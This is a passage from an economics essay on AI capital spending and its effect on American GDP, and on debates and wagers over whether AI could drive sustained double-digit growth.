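| Year | Spending, billion dollars | Share of American GDP | Increase as a share of the previous year's GDP |
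|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | – |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | – |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 1.1% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, so this boom is already larger. The figures overstate its direct effect on American output because they include spending abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Many of the chips are also imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Still, the effect on growth is considerable. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. For the four quarters to September 2026, Business Today put the contribution of AI-related capital spending at 1.39 percentage points, according to a notice beside EconoTimes' *AI Economy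 Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

None of this requires machines to have taken over any work. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the same way as building a warehouse, and statisticians count the building whether its computers prove useful or stand idle.

The contribution to growth is also temporary unless spending keeps climbing. If the five companies spent as much in 2028 as in 2027, their investment would add nothing to growth in 2028, however many data centres they built. To add 1.2 points every year from 2026 on, with GDP growing by about 3 percent a year, their investment would have to exceed a tenth of GDP within ten years. A building boom can lead to lasting growth only if what it produces goes on to raise output elsewhere.

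Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that consumers and firms are adopting AI quickly, but that most firms use it little or not at all. Companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation.

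AI's effect on productivity has so far been small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Effects on employment are also small and mixed, apart from some signs of an effect among young workers and in a few narrow occupations. Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it may not reflect a very recent change, but it is consistent with the tracker's neutral readings for productivity.

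Official statistics can also err in the other direction. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a current expense, although the results last for years. GDP can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts spending on data centres, while understating the wider gains in productivity. Weak productivity figures early in a boom are compatible with either a lasting change or a temporary surge.

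### What the spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter try to infer from investment figures what AI companies must believe about their future productivity. In their model, the capital an AI company wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity doubles, each machine earns more than it costs, and the company buys machines until it has twice as many. They can therefore use the amount of capital companies are adding to calculate the rise in productivity that would justify it. For the spending expected by 2027, this rise is about 2.7-fold in the AI sector.

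That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or a little over one point a year. It is a level effect, but already much larger than Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1 percent over ten years. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If the two chances are independent, the probability of no further jump is one in four, as is the probability of two. Two further jumps would make AI companies about 20 times as productive as before the boom. The extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 points in the abstract, but the introduction gives only about 40 for the most extreme case.

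The calculation depends on companies being right on average. They could be building too much because each fears falling behind the others, as telecommunications companies did in the 1990s. The investment figures can also be used to estimate only the size of the first jump. Growth after 2030 depends on how often further jumps follow, and Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices that the probability of one is about 4 percent a year. Long-run growth in their analysis is thus a series of level effects that may or may not continue, and the evidence that they will is what investors were willing to pay for shares in 2026.

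### The case against double-digit growth soon

Economists and people who work in AI still disagree widely about what will happen next, though Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests they disagree less about AI itself than about their starting assumptions. Moll and Imas, two economists who expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, nonetheless think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast. They also note that of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches double digits.

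Moll and Imas advise people to think about levels first, by asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, and then to work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot but takes only 4.7 percent growth a year, while 30 years of growth at 16.6 percent would make people a hundred times as rich. Moll and Imas expect most people who start from levels to give much lower growth estimates.

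This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but intuitions about levels also come from past growth, which may be a poor guide to growth under full automation. In 1978 hardly anyone would have guessed how rich China would be 45 years later. Starting from levels can also imply higher growth rates than expected, as Moll and Imas recognise, because growth would rise gradually from 2 percent. If it rose evenly over the 15 years, a doubling of output would require growth of about 7.5 percent in the last year, and a tripling about 13 percent. Someone who finds a tripling plausible should therefore also find some years of double-digit growth plausible.

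Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows a growth explosion. Their objection is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of shifting to goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. There are customers for the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
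4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a great deal of value.
5. AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

The five assumptions aren't independent. AI that could do most research would probably also be good at finding ways to automate other work and at defending computer systems. So if each assumption had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would probably be higher than the 17 percent it would be if they were independent.

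A more basic reply is that some of the assumptions are unnecessary. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, the economy grows fast without the fifth assumption. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that models in which AI automates production typically predict faster growth, and that automating research increases it further. Automation also does not have to reach the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the GATE model may exceed 20 percent when machines do only 30 percent of tasks.

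The second assumption matters most for how long growth lasts, and critics have answers to it too. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once machines have taken over the weak links. Restrepo argues that the work left to people at that point need not limit growth, and Coey expects firms to direct their research at the remaining bottlenecks. These are good reasons to doubt that weak links will hold growth down forever, but much weaker reasons to expect the last of them to disappear within 15 years.

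The assumption about investment is probably the hardest to satisfy soon. In GATE's standard simulation, a planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about thirty times what the five largest builders expect to spend in 2026. If their spending kept doubling every year, it would reach that amount in five years, but that would be most of American GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks, and found none decisive. Moll and Imas could agree, since they don't deny that explosive growth is possible.

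Their case therefore seems strong for the next five years and weaker for the end of their 15-year period, when capable robots and much larger factories could exist. It is also little evidence about whether faster growth would last. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, and 15 years of 4 to 5 percent growth could be either a complete, modest surge or the slow start of an acceleration. The next few years may not show which camp is right. Elon Musk endorsed a prediction that the economy would double within single years in the 2030s, but 24/7 Wall St. reports that his guess for 2027 is only that growth will be above 3.3 percent, a range that includes Moll and Imas's baseline.

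### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet money on his view. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the participants agreed to on the social network X in August 2026. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win.

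The side betting on fast growth staked $60,000 against $240,000, with MacAskill's $10,000 set against Moll's $40,000. At four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20 percent chance of winning. In November, EconoTimes reported larger stakes for Moll and named Dwarkesh Patel and Robin Hanson as participants on opposite sides, so the bet may have grown since August. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

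Under the bet's terms, a rebound from a recession doesn't qualify, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bet ends as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, and later revisions to the data can't reopen it.

But neither result would settle whether fast growth lasts. A single year of 15 percent growth is enough for MacAskill's side to win, even if growth returns to 2 percent the year after. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario comes close to that threshold in 2030, and without robots most of its extra growth would fade during the 2030s. Moll would win even if output per person grew by 14 percent every year from 2027 to 2033, ending 2.5 times as high. He would also win if growth stayed ordinary until 2033 and became explosive in 2040.

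An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders has the same limitation, although it runs until 2043. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output or energy consumption in any one year exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak.

A bet on whether high growth will last would have to depend on what happens after the boom is well under way. In the three invented economies, for example, the bet could be on average growth over the ten years after growth first reaches 12 percent. That average would be 6.5 percent in the surge, 12 percent after the step change and about 17 percent in the acceleration. A threshold of 10 percent would separate the surge from the other two, but the bet could not be settled until year 20.
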